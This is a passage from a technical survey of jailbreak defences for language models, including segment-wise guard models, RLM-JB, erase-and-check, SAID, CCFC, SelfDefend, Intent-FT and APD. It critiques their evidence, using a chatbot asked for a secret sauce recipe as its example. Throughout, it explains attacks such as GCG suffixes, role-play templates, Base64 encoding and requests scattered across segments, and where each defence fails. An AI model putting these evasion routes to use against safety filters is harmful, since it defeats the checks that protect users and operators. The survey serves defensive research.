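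*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) argues that judging a long text sentence by sentence is resource-intensive and overlooks how harmful content interacts with its surroundings. For example, a threat quoted in a court report looks much like a real threat when it is judged without the rest of the report.

### Harm that no segment contains

Context can also make innocent segments harmful in combination, and no guard model, however accurate, can correct this under the act-on-any rule.

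The scattered message puts its questions about ingredients, quantities and mixing in separate segments. If the guard model flags the ingredients question, it would also flag it for a customer with an allergy who asked only that, because it judges each segment without the others. The shop therefore can't block the combined message without also blocking everyone who sends the flagged question alone. If the guard model correctly passes each question as harmless on its own, the rule must pass all three together.

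Overlapping windows help only if the related questions are close enough to share a window. If every window looks safe to the guard model, the combined verdict is also "safe". *HaloGuard 1.0* claims more, presenting sliding windows as a way to catch attackers who spread a request across a long input so that each region looks safe. Catching a request whose parts never share a window requires a defence that puts them back together.

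### RLM-JB

RLM-JB, a detector from Shavit's (2026) *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection*, is supposed to do that as well as judge the segments. Its main model writes and runs short programs that call worker models to examine parts of the input.

RLM-JB first decodes text that appears to be in Base64. It keeps texts under 200 characters whole and splits longer ones into paragraphs. If splitting produces fewer than two segments, it cuts the text into blocks of 1,200 characters. Workers then judge the segments in parallel. Each returns a verdict, a confidence score and a list of suspicious features, which RLM-JB combines into a decision about the whole text.

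If a customer sent the play about the retiring cook in Base64, RLM-JB would decode it, split it into paragraphs and give each to a worker. The worker with the second scene would receive a request for the house sauce recipe without most of the play around it.

Shavit tested the detector with 400 attack prompts in the style of AutoDAN and 200 benign prompts. Recall was 92.5% with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judging model, 97.0% with GPT-4o and 98.0% with GPT-5.2. The false positive rates were 0%, 0.5% and 2.0%, respectively. (The results tables label recall "ASR", which usually means attack success rate, but higher values here are better for the defender.) Without the decoding, cutting and combining, GPT-5.2 had a recall of 59.57%. The full procedure took up to three times as long.

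The size of that improvement is hard to trust, because the figures for GPT-5.2 on its own are inconsistent. They include a precision of 100%, which would mean no false alarms, and an FPR of 1.67%, which requires at least one. A precision of 100% and a recall of 59.57% would also give an F1 of about 74.7%, but the table has 69.71%. In addition, 59.57% of 400 prompts and 1.67% of 200 are not whole numbers, so the baseline was probably run on a different set. The figures for RLM-JB have none of these problems.

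The attacks tested also suit the method. AutoDAN leaves the request readable after its story, so a single segment can often contain the whole request. Shavit acknowledges that the evaluation did not cover attackers who optimise directly against the detector, and that the false positive rates are approximate because a language model wrote the benign prompts.

There is a larger gap between RLM-JB's description and its specification. In the main text, the detector links segments that contribute different parts of an attack, such as one that tells the model to ignore its instructions and one that contains the request. The mathematical appendix instead specifies the act-on-any rule, followed by a few overrides. Each worker receives its own segment, the segment's number and the total number of segments, but no other text. The overrides check the whole text, but only for particular signs, such as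 indirect instructions for weapons or suspicious decoded content. Nothing in the appendix would connect the questions about ingredients, quantities and mixing.

One override in RLM-JB works in the other direction, changing a verdict of "malicious" to "safe" if the text looks like reporting and has no signs of weapon instructions. This probably prevents some false alarms on news articles, but a suitable disguise could also cancel a correct verdict. The appendix includes a theorem that one correctly identified malicious segment makes the whole verdict malicious, but it holds only before the overrides are applied.

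RLM-JB also treats a worker's unreadable verdict as "safe". This is risky because a hostile prompt can disrupt the judge as well as the chatbot. Chen and colleagues found that one kind of long attack prompt made the guard model YuFeng-XGuard produce unreadable verdicts 88% of the time. Short segments might cause fewer failures, but it would be safer to treat each failure as an alarm, or at least to try again.

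The segments overlap in the main text's description but not in the appendix's, where a request that crosses a boundary between segments would be split. The appendix also states that the splitter keeps only paragraphs above a minimum length and that the segments together make up the whole text. Both can be true only if no paragraph is too short to keep.

### Erase-and-check: a guarantee with conditions

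The defences described so far have been tested, but none is guaranteed to detect a new attack. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proves such a guarantee for a limited kind of attack. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes pieces of the prompt and judges what remains.

The simplest form of this defence is meant for attacks such as GCG that add text to the end of a request. The defender chooses *d*, the maximum number of tokens to remove. A safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to *d*. If the filter flags any of these versions, the defence blocks the prompt.

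Suppose the shop's filter flags "give me the house sauce recipe", but an attacker finds eight tokens of gibberish that make the filter miss the request when added to the end. With *d* = 20, the shop also checks the message with its last eight tokens removed. That version is the original request, so the filter flags it.

The proof is the same argument in general form. Let *P* be a harmful prompt and *α* any addition to its end, of at most *d* tokens. One of the shortened versions of *P* + *α* must be exactly *P*. The act-on-any rule makes the defence at least as likely to block *P* + *α* as the filter is to flag *P*:

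Pr[erase-and-check blocks *P* + *α*] ≥ Pr[the filter flags *P*]

The attacker's choice of *α* doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The guarantee therefore holds whichever algorithm produced the addition and however long the search ran, even if the attacker knew about the defence. So it can be calculated without running any attacks, by testing the filter on plain harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues did this with AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of its 520 prompts. DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained as a classifier, flagged all 120 prompts kept for testing.

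Without the erasing step, a filter that scores well on plain prompts offers little protection. A version of GCG adapted to attack the DistilBERT filter got every harmful prompt past it by adding 20 tokens.

The guarantee depends on the act-on-any rule, under which one recognisable version is enough. Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote over the shortened versions and showed that the vote could certify additions of at most half of *d*, because a longer addition can appear in most of the versions and decide the result.

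But the rule again lets false alarms accumulate, this time across many near-copies of the same prompt. The researchers reduced them by instructing Llama 2 to call short or incomplete text "not harmful" and by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts. When erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, the defence passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The safe prompts were simple questions, such as how solar energy works, and averaged about 14 tokens.

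The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. These are the numbers of checks for a 200-token message with up to 20 tokens erased:

| Where the added tokens may be | What the defence erases | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block of 1 to 20 tokens | 3,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | Every set of 1 to 20 tokens | More than 10^27 |

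The method in the last row is too slow for real messages. Erasing every set of up to six tokens took 28 seconds per prompt with DistilBERT, even on test prompts of about 14 tokens.

Kumar and colleagues also tried shortcuts. One checked a random 30% of the versions with tokens removed from the end and caught more than 90% of the GCG attacks in about 0.03 seconds. Another repeatedly removed the token whose removal most raised the filter's harmfulness score, and caught more than 94% in nine rounds. Neither has the guarantee, and the attacks were optimised only against the filter, so the results may not hold against an attacker who also optimises against the shortcut.

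The theorem's conditions matter more than the computation required. The theorem requires *P* to appear token for token in the attacker's prompt. Rewording, translating or encoding the request breaks that condition. An attacker can try different wordings until the filter misses the plain request, and the right-hand side of the inequality is then zero for that wording. The 92% is an average over a fixed list of requests, so it does not measure how well the filter catches requests rewritten to evade it. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful prompt itself to future work.

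A role-play template can keep the request intact and still fall outside the guarantee because the template is too long. The play about the retiring cook might have a few hundred tokens on either side of the request. The method extends to several blocks of added text, but *d* would have to exceed the length of the longest block, and the number of checks grows rapidly with each extra block.

Splitting the request usually breaks the condition too. If the attacker keeps the original words in order and inserts others among them, the version in the last row of the table still applies, up to *d* added tokens. But the questions about ingredients, quantities and mixing do not contain the original words in order, so erasing tokens cannot turn them into "give me the house sauce recipe".

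### Transcribing the prompt before judging it

All of these methods cut or erase text without regard to its structure. When a prompt contains code or a data file, a model can instead extract the prompt's natural pieces, such as sentences and the quoted text inside the code.

In *BreakFun*, Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025) tested a guardrail of this kind, which they call Adversarial Prompt Deconstruction. A second language model copies out every ordinary sentence in the prompt and every piece of quoted text inside the prompt's code or formatting. It then judges each piece separately and applies the act-on-any rule. If a customer sent the sandwich shop an order form in a data format, with a request for the sauce recipe in the special instructions field, the model would list that request by itself before judging it.

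The researchers compared this with asking the same models to judge the raw prompt. On harmful prompts with a code-like structure, detection rose from 70% to 100% with Gemma3 12B, from 50% to 91% with Ministral 8B, and from 62% to 87% with Qwen3 8B. With the other instructions but no copying step, detection reached only 77%, 61% and 64%, so most of the improvement came from copying out the text. RePD's instruction to restate the question before answering may help for a similar reason.

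The guardrail made few mistakes on ordinary harmless prompts, passing 99–100% of them. On borderline prompts, which are harmless but ambiguous, the false alarms were more frequent:

| Judge | Borderline prompts wrongly flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with Gemma3 12B | 12% | 100% |
| Guardrail with Ministral 8B | 10% | 91% |
| Guardrail with Qwen3 8B | 3% | 87% |
| Llama Guard 4, without the guardrail | 0% | 63% |

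Of the three models, those that caught more attacks also raised more false alarms. Llama Guard 4 raised none on these prompts but missed over a third of the harmful ones. The simple formula for independent errors doesn't apply directly here, because one model writes out and judges all the pieces in a single response and has the other pieces in its context while judging each one.

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas describe the procedure as a way to study why structured prompts mislead a safety judge, not as a finished defence, and they did not test it against adaptive attacks. Every prompt needs an extra model call, which takes longer than an ordinary safety check because the model has to repeat the prompt's text. They expect false positives to be most likely on harmless prompts with large data structures like those in the attacks, but they did not test such prompts. For the sandwich shop, these might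 be bulk catering orders from another company's software.

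## Extracting what the user is asking for

Copying out the text of a prompt exposes a forbidden request only if the prompt states it, and the bedtime-story jailbreak doesn't state its request. A defence can instead have a model restate in its own words what the user wants, then judge the restatement. This helps when the restatement makes an implied request explicit ("the customer wants the house sauce recipe"), but a restatement that leaves the request out hides it from the defence.

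### How SAID works

*SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a procedure that needs no training and no access to the model's internal calculations. The protected model *M* extracts the intents from the prompt, is tested on each one, and answers the prompt if it refuses none of them.

SAID first places the user's prompt *P* inside an instruction to ignore stories, examples and formatting tricks and to output only the user's core goal. The instruction doesn't mention harm, because a warning might make the model refuse harmless prompts. A parser turns the reply into a set of intents, *S* = {*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}. If *P* is longer than 500 tokens, SAID cuts it into *N* segments, extracts intents from each one separately and takes the union of the results:

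*S* = *S*⁽¹⁾ ∪ *S*⁽²⁾ ∪ … ∪ *S*⁽ᴺ⁾

SAID then puts a short prefix *π* in front of each intent and sends the result to the model:

*y*ᵢ = *M*(*π* ⊕ *s*ᵢ)

Here ⊕ joins two pieces of text. The model may write up to 100 tokens in response to this probe, and SAID searches them for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". The act-on-any rule then combines the results:

*D* = Refusal(*y*₁) ∨ Refusal(*y*₂) ∨ … ∨ Refusal(*y*ₖ)

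If the model refused at least one intent, *D* is 1 and SAID refuses the whole prompt. Otherwise, the model receives *P* exactly as the user wrote it and answers it.

For the play about the retiring cook, the extracted intent might be "get the recipe for the house sauce". With the prefix "Can I", the probe is a plain request of the kind the shop trained its chatbot to refuse. The chatbot refuses, so SAID blocks the play.

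The search for refusal phrases is crude. Models sometimes apologise and then comply, which makes such searches unreliable for scoring a defence, as Chen and colleagues warn. This does no damage in a probe, because the apology blocks the prompt whatever follows it. Missing a refusal in unusual words is more dangerous, because SAID then treats the intent as safe.

To choose the prefix, Chen and colleagues had a separate language model write 50 candidates and tried them on a validation set of plain harmful requests and everyday harmless ones. Safe(*π*) is the share of the harmful requests that the model refuses after the prefix, and Useful(*π*) is the share of the harmless ones that it answers properly. For each protected model, they picked the prefix that maximises

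Safe(*π*), subject to Useful(*π*) ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is the lowest usefulness that the designer will accept. Small changes in wording made a large difference. On Guanaco, one of the four test models, "Can I" did well on both measures, while a longer opening beginning "Could you explain" led the model to refuse far fewer harmful requests. An irrelevant remark about feeling sad reduced the number of proper answers to harmless ones. This sensitivity is a warning as well as a reason to choose the prefix carefully, since an attacker can influence the wording of the extracted intent.

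### SAID's results

The test covered four open models and six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, DeepInception, SAP30 (a set of prompts refined over several rounds) and SIJ (which manipulates the formatting of the conversation). A GPT-based judge scored each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful). For usefulness, GPT-4.1-Mini scored answers to 800 harmless prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy.

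Chen and colleagues also tested Intention Analysis, an earlier defence in which the model states the user's intention and then answers in the same conversation. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*.

| Model | Harm: no defence | Harm: Intention Analysis | Harm: SAID | Usefulness: no defence | Usefulness: Intention Analysis | Usefulness: SAID |
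|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.34 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 3.842 | 3.334 | 3.758 |
| Llama2-7B | 1.55 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.063 | 2.410 | 3.997 |
| Guanaco-13B | 4.16 | 2.26 | 1.27 | 3.662 | 3.278 | 3.389 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.05 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.007 | 3.612 | 3.974 |

SAID and Intention Analysis are about equally safe on three of the four models, and SAID is much safer on Guanaco. SAID also gives more useful answers on all four. The difference in usefulness is largest on Llama2-7B, where Intention Analysis scores almost 1.6 points lower than SAID on usefulness and only 0.03 points higher on safety.

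A mean harm score puts limits on the attack success rate. If the judge gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5 with a mean of *m*, the share of answers that scored above 1 is between (*m* − 1)/4, if those answers all scored 5, and *m* − 1, if they all scored 2. With SAID, between 1.25% and 5% of Vicuna-7B's answers were therefore at least slightly harmful, compared with about 7% to 27% of Guanaco's. DeepInception was the hardest attack for SAID on Guanaco, with a mean score of 1.94, so at least 23% of those answers were at least slightly harmful. SafeDecoding, a defence that adjusts the probabilities of the model's next words, did better there, with a mean of 1.74.

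SAID multiplied the average time per token by 1.32 on Vicuna-7B, 1.04 on Llama2-7B, 1.24 on Guanaco and 1.34 on Vicuna-13B. Intention Analysis multiplied it by between 1.96 and 2.40. These ratios don't measure how long a user waits for the first word, which SAID can't send until it has extracted and probed the intents.

In an ablation on Guanaco, Chen and colleagues added the parts of SAID one at a time. Extracting the intent alone reduced harm from SAP30 and SIJ. DeepInception remained difficult to defend against until they also split long prompts before extraction. Adding the chosen prefix further reduced harm from all three attacks. Each part seems to contribute, although the ablation covers only one model and half of the attacks.

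### Several requests in one sentence

SAID's formulas allow any number of intents, but its published extraction instruction calls for "one concise sentence" about the user's core goal. A prompt of up to 500 tokens should therefore produce a single intent, so the act-on-any rule has only one result to work with. Suppose a customer asks for help planning a birthday lunch, describes the tastes of twelve guests, and adds a line requesting the house sauce recipe. "The customer wants to plan a birthday lunch" is a fair one-sentence summary, but it omits the recipe request and would pass the probe.

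Asking for one sentence also lets the model connect related questions. If the scattered message about ingredients, quantities and mixing is short enough for the model to read all at once, the model can summarise it as an attempt to learn the recipe. Writing a separate intent for each question would hide that shared purpose. A single intent also gives the probe only one chance to raise a false alarm, whereas false alarms accumulate under the act-on-any rule. A designer could get some of the benefits of both approaches by asking for a list of requests and one overall goal, then probing everything.

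With longer prompts, SAID extracts one intent per segment and pools the intents without combining them into a summary. If the scattered questions fall in different segments, the model probes three innocent intents separately. Chen and colleagues present the splitting as a way to handle goals spread across a prompt, and it did help against DeepInception. But the procedure never reassembles a scattered request, so splitting may have helped because a request is easier to find in a shorter text.

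### Answering the prompt that passed

SAID's last step also makes extraction errors more serious. When every intent passes, the model answers the original prompt, including any request the extraction missed. The customer with the birthday lunch would get a menu and then, quite possibly, the recipe. If the missed request was inside a role-play story, the model would receive that story unchanged.

RePD-M avoids this by passing on only the extracted question, though it serves harmless users somewhat less well. SAID keeps the user's wording, which probably helps explain its high usefulness scores. A defence can keep the original prompt without fully trusting the extraction if it also checks the answer.

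Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CCFC*, do this. Their defence (the name stands for "Core & Core-Full-Core") extracts a core question *Q* from the prompt *P* with the help of a few worked examples. The protected model then writes two answers:

*R*₁ = *M*(*Q*)

*R*₂ = *M*(*Q* ‖ *P* ‖ *Q*)

*R*₁ is the answer to the core question alone. *R*₂ is the answer to the full prompt with the core question repeated before and after it. This format keeps the context but disrupts attacks that depend on the order of the text. If either answer is a refusal, or if a safety classifier labels either one harmful, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets *R*₂.

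On Vicuna-7B, CCFC reduced the ASR from 100% to 6% for GCG, from 88% to 0% for AutoDAN, from 88% to 2% for PAIR and from 100% to 2% for DeepInception. These figures come from the results table, and the text beside it gives slightly different ones. The evaluation identified successful attacks by searching for refusal phrases. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of two, which suggests about 50 prompts per attack, so differences of 2 points mean little. Average usefulness hardly changed, at 4.353 with CCFC and 4.339 without it.

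One of Hu and colleagues' examples shows how much CCFC can depend on its final harm check. The attack presented a harmful request as part of a video game. The extraction instruction told the model to ignore role-play, but the extracted question still described a fictional game. The model refused neither version, and its answer to the full prompt began to give real help. Only the harm check stopped that answer. In the shop, this would be like extracting "how would a cook in a play explain the house sauce?" and relying on a final check of the reply to catch the recipe.

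### A second model that watches in parallel

CCFC has to finish two answers before it can release one. SelfDefend, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *SELFDEFEND*, saves time by running a detector alongside the protected model. The protected model starts answering at once, but the system holds the answer back until the detector returns "No", meaning it found no violation. For ordinary prompts this usually happens quickly. With the detectors the researchers trained, the average extra delay over all test prompts was less than 0.1 seconds.

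The detector can either quote the part of the prompt that might break the rules (the direct version) or summarise the request in one sentence and then quote any forbidden part of the summary (the intent version). For the play, the direct version might return the stage direction in which the cook explains the sauce, and the intent version might summarise the request as "the user wants the house sauce recipe in the form of a scene".

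To make a cheap detector, Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-7B on GPT-4's responses to the two detection prompts for 38,961 messages from an earlier safety-testing project. Averaged over ten kinds of attack, the intent version lowered GPT-3.5's ASR from about 65% to 13%, and GPT-4's from about 32% to 9%. For most attacks, the researchers counted an answer as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. GPT-3.5 answered 97.5% of 805 ordinary prompts with the intent version, compared with 97.7% without the defence and 94.8% with the direct version.

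Quoting works badly when the prompt contains no offending phrase. DrAttack breaks a request into fragments within a single prompt and replaces some words with harmless ones. Against GPT-3.5, it succeeded 62% of the time with the direct version of the defence, which quotes, and 16% with the intent version, which summarises. This is good evidence that a summary can sometimes recover a request an attacker has split up, provided all the pieces are in the same prompt.

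### Training the model to state the intent

Prompted extraction relies on the model's existing ability to work out what the user wants. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) introduces Intent-FT, a method that trains the model to do this at the start of every response.

For each training example with a disguised harmful request, Yeo and colleagues gave a stronger model both the disguised prompt and the plain request behind it, so it could write a correct explanation of how one led to the other, followed by a safe reply. They used only 100 such examples and about 500 harmless prompts with intents written in the same style. The harmless examples keep the trained model from learning that stating an intent always leads to a refusal.

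They tested the method with strong attacks that search for a working prompt, including PAIR and Adaptive Attack, which combines a handwritten template with an optimised string of characters. GPT-4.1 scored the answers for harm, and only a 10 out of 10 counted as a successful attack.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88% | 32% | 19% |
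| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive Attack | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Adaptive Attack | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Adaptive Attack | 63% | 48% | 0% |

No attack in the study exceeded a 50% success rate against Intent-FT. However, part of the improvement against Adaptive Attack may come from a weaker search. That attack normally guides its search by the probability of a compliant first word, but a model trained with Intent-FT always starts by stating an intent. The researchers had to use the presence of refusal phrases instead, which is probably less informative.

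Training with the harmless examples alone left the model vulnerable, while 60 harmful examples were enough for a robust defence. The model must therefore be trained to recognise disguised requests as well as to write down an intent. With the method, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini refused fewer harmless questions containing alarming words than before, such as a student asking how to "smash" an exam. The effect on reasoning test scores ranged from a loss of 4.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.9.

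### Whether Intention Analysis depends on the intention

Results for Intention Analysis vary widely between studies. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it lowered the average ASR on Vicuna-7B from 79.0% to 2.85%, but Yeo and colleagues found that PAIR still succeeded against it 89% of the time on Qwen. The most likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues mostly used existing jailbreaks and a GCG string optimised on undefended models, while PAIR and Adaptive Attack kept searching with the defence in place.

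The studies also disagree about how much Intention Analysis reduces usefulness. Zhang and colleagues measured no loss on Llama2-7B, whose win rate against an older OpenAI model was 57.5% before and 57.6% after. Chen and colleagues found the steep fall to 2.410. The two tests used different prompts and judges, but a loss that large should have appeared in both. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Llama2-7B often refused jailbreak prompts when asked only to describe their intention. If it also refused harmless prompts at this step in the later test, its usefulness would have fallen sharply. Yeo and colleagues also found more needless refusals with Intention Analysis, and blamed its repeated safety reminders.

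Those reminders may also provide much of the protection. Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated intentions with a blank marker in one test and with random tokens in another. Even with every intention replaced, the ASR stayed below 10%, far lower than without the defence, though correct intentions lowered it further. Zhang and colleagues attribute the protection that remained to the format of the conversation, in which the model appears to have already analysed the request. A low ASR for this kind of defence is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the prompt.

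Their direct measure of understanding is also weak. They report that several models recognised almost all the intentions, but they count a response as correct if it begins with the required phrase, "The essential intention of the query is". One of their published examples would pass this test even though the model states the wrong intention. The prompt asked for help evicting a neighbourhood's residents by any means necessary, and the model described the intention as demolishing the area *while ensuring the residents' safety and well-being*. The model then refused, but a separate judge given only that description might well have approved the request.

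The content of the intention does matter when it is accurate and the model acts on it. Yeo and colleagues took PAIR prompts that had succeeded on the undefended models and added intentions written by models trained with Intent-FT. This stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and many on Llama, but helped Qwen much less, which they attribute to Qwen's weaker safety training.

### Whether the extractor is harder to fool

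Extracting a request is likely to be more robust to jailbreaks than answering it. A model can accurately describe a harmful request without fulfilling it, so extraction doesn't involve the competing objectives that answering does. But the extractor still has to interpret the attacker's text, which can mislead it or contain instructions addressed to it.

If an attack has to get past the extractor and the protected model's own refusal, the chance of a leak is

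Pr[leak] = Pr[model answers] × Pr[extractor misses | model answers]

The last term is the extractor's miss rate on the prompts that have already fooled the model. When one model does both jobs, this rate can be much higher than the extractor's miss rate on all prompts.

SelfDefend provides the most direct test, because Wang and colleagues also ran it with the same model as detector and target. The results for PAIR show both how much the detection prompt matters and how far the errors overlap. The last column divides the rate at which both failed by the rate at which the model answered:

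| Model in both roles | Detector's task | Model answered | Detector missed | Both failed | Detector missed, among prompts the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Quote the offending part | 72% | 77% | 60% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | Summarise the intent | 72% | 37% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | Quote the offending part | 33% | 11% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | Summarise the intent | 33% | 21% | 18% | 55% |

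With the quoting task, GPT-3.5 was easier to fool as a detector than as a chatbot on nine of the ten attacks, and the tenth was a tie. On one set of role-play jailbreaks, the undefended model answered 26% of the prompts, while the detector missed 98%. Asking for a summary reversed the result for eight of the ten attacks. With either task, GPT-4 was the better detector on most attacks, so the premise can hold for a capable model and fail for a weaker one.

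GPT-4's errors overlapped heavily, though. PAIR got past both the quoting detector and the model 10% of the time, compared with about 3.6% if the errors had been independent. PAIR searches for prompts that the target misreads, and another copy of the same model will often misread them in the same way. SAID is exposed to the same problem because one model extracts the intent, responds to the probe and writes the answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SAID may inherit the weaknesses of the model it protects.

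A separate extractor reduces the overlap but may not be able to interpret everything the protected model can. SelfDefend's small detectors were trained only on English messages. When they screened harmful requests in Bengali for GPT-3.5, the intent detector missed 58% and the direct detector missed 75%. GPT-3.5 answered 39% of these requests without a defence, 26% with the intent detector and 30% with the direct one. Across the ten attacks together, however, the intent detector missed about 19%, compared with 32% for GPT-3.5 doing the same task, so training for the task can evidently make up for a large difference in model size.

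Attackers can also optimise directly against the extractor, and SelfDefend is one of the few defences here tested this way. GCG fooled its trained detectors only 8–9% of the time when aimed at them alone, compared with 100% for the guard model Llama Guard. This test may understate the intent version's weakness, because the attack tried to make the detector state the harmful goal accurately and then declare it harmless, a contradiction that its training discourages. A misleading summary would serve an attacker equally well and may be easier to obtain. In a different test, text meant to distract the detectors caused the intent version to pass 17% of plain harmful requests and the direct version to pass 21%.

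Better training and separate models can make extraction more reliable, but the extractor still has to restate the attacker's request correctly. Some newer defences skip this restatement. For example, SENTINEL, described in *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), infers the intent by matching parts of the prompt to the answer as the model writes it.

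## Separating harmful parts in numerical representations of text

A defence can look for the harmful part of a request in the numbers that a language model computes from the text, instead of restating the request in words. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its layers then update each list based on the other tokens, and the updated lists are called hidden states. The hidden state at the word "sauce" can therefore differ between a request for a recipe and a request for extra sauce on a sandwich.

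Each list of numbers is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a defence can measure the distance between two passages or split a point into components. If it splits a point, its designers need some reason to believe that one of the components represents harm.

### Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement

Fang and Fang (2026), in *Disentangling Adversarial Prompts*, propose a defence called Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement (APD), which tries to remove the harmful part of a prompt and answer the rest. It has five steps:

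1. BERT, an older language model, turns every token of the prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the embeddings into 128 numbers. A VAE consists of an encoder, which compresses its input and adds some random noise, and a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the input.
3. APD builds a graph that links the prompt's words by similarity and calculates some properties of its structure.
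4. A small classifier uses the 128 numbers and the graph's properties to label the prompt as adversarial or benign.
5. If the label is "adversarial", APD deletes or rewords the harmful part and sends what is left to the protected model.

Ideally, the sandwich shop's chatbot would receive the play about the retiring cook without the request for the house sauce recipe, and would reply to the customer with a harmless scene. APD must therefore identify the words to remove. Fang and Fang assume that some of the 128 numbers, *z*ₐ, describe the harmful part of the prompt and the others, *z*_b, describe the harmless part.

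### What the training objective rewards

The VAE's training minimises

*L* = −E[log *p*(*E* | *z*)] + *β* D_KL(*q*(*z* | *E*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

where *E* is the prompt's embeddings and *z* is the compressed version. The first term is low when the decoder reconstructs the embeddings well. The second measures how far the encoder's output *q* departs from a fixed distribution *p*, in which all 128 numbers are independent. *β* sets the weight of the second term and is 0.5 in APD.

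This formula has no term for harm. Swapping a number in *z*ₐ with one in *z*_b, and adjusting the decoder to match, would leave the loss unchanged. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't push the encoder to put information about harm in *z*ₐ, or to keep it in one place.

Fang and Fang argue that the second term at least makes *z*ₐ and *z*_b independent. They split it into D_KL(*q*(*z*ₐ, *z*_b | *E*) ‖ *p*(*z*ₐ)*p*(*z*_b)) plus the mutual information between the two parts, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. But *p*(*z*) equals *p*(*z*ₐ)*p*(*z*_b) here, so the first piece is already the whole term, and the equation holds only if the mutual information is zero to begin with. The correct formula is

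D_KL(*q*(*z* | *E*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) = D_KL(*q*(*z*ₐ | *E*) ‖ *p*(*z*ₐ)) + D_KL(*q*(*z*_b | *E*) ‖ *p*(*z*_b)) + *I*(*z*ₐ; *z*_b | *E*)

This penalises mutual information only in the noise around a single prompt. A standard VAE draws that noise separately for each number, so the last term is zero before training starts, even if both parts carry the same information about the prompt. Averaged over many prompts, the penalty favours independent parts, but *β* = 0.5 gives it half the weight it has in an ordinary VAE.

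Even if the components were independent, unlabelled data alone could not identify them, however much of it there was. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For example, let *u* be how harmful a prompt is and *v* how polite it is, and suppose that they are independent and each follow the standard normal distribution. Then (*u* + *v*)/√2 and (*u* − *v*)/√2, which each mix harm with politeness, are also independent and follow the same distribution. A method that uses only the prompts therefore cannot determine which pair is the true one.

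The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that leads a particular method to the right answer, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out. Locatello and colleagues looked for evidence of this by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels.

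APD uses labels only to train the classifier in step 4. Labels on whole prompts teach the classifier to recognise attacks but do not mark which words are harmful, and Fang and Fang do not describe how APD uses the classifier's output to find those words. They also argue, correctly, that processing the harmful and harmless parts separately cannot make them more dependent on each other, but this argument assumes that the embeddings have already been divided.

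### What a cut in the graph separates

APD's graph weights the link between two words by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The graph's Laplacian is *L* = *D* − *A*, where *A* is the matrix of these weights and *D* is the diagonal matrix of each word's total weight. The Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, *λ*₂, is close to zero when the words form two groups with only weak links between them.

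Fang and Fang connect *λ*₂ to harm through Cheeger's inequality, which bounds how easily a graph can be cut in two. For any cut, divide the total weight of the severed links by the number of words in the smaller group. The Cheeger constant *h* is the lowest value that any cut achieves, and Fang and Fang state that

*λ*₂/2 ≤ *h* ≤ √(2*λ*₂)

The upper bound is wrong for this Laplacian. Suppose ten words are each linked to all the others with weight 1. The best cut splits them into two groups of five and severs 25 links, so *h* = 5. But *λ*₂ is 10, so the bound √(2*λ*₂) is about 4.5, which is less than *h*. A correct upper bound is √(2*dλ*₂), where *d* is the largest total weight at any word. In this example *d* is 9 and the bound is about 13.4.

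Correcting the bound doesn't help much, because it concerns how loosely the words are connected, not what they ask for. A message that orders a sandwich and then asks about parking has two loosely connected groups of words, both harmless, while "Give me the house sauce recipe" has one tight group and is forbidden. In the play, the disguise and the request both use kitchen words, so the easiest cut might separate cooking from retirement and leave the request attached to much of its disguise.

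*λ*₂ could still help a classifier if attacks happen to have unusual graphs, which they might because jailbreak templates are often long. When every pair of *n* words has the same link weight, *λ*₂ is *n* times that weight, so it partly measures prompt length.

### APD's results

The experiments used three datasets with 21,000 prompts in total, 15% of them for testing. APD's mean detection accuracy was 92.3% and its mean false positive rate was 3.7%. It reduced harmful outputs by 87.4% and took 12.3 milliseconds per prompt. The most accurate of the four alternatives, a model trained on adversarial prompts, had an accuracy of 86.7% and a false positive rate of 6.0%.

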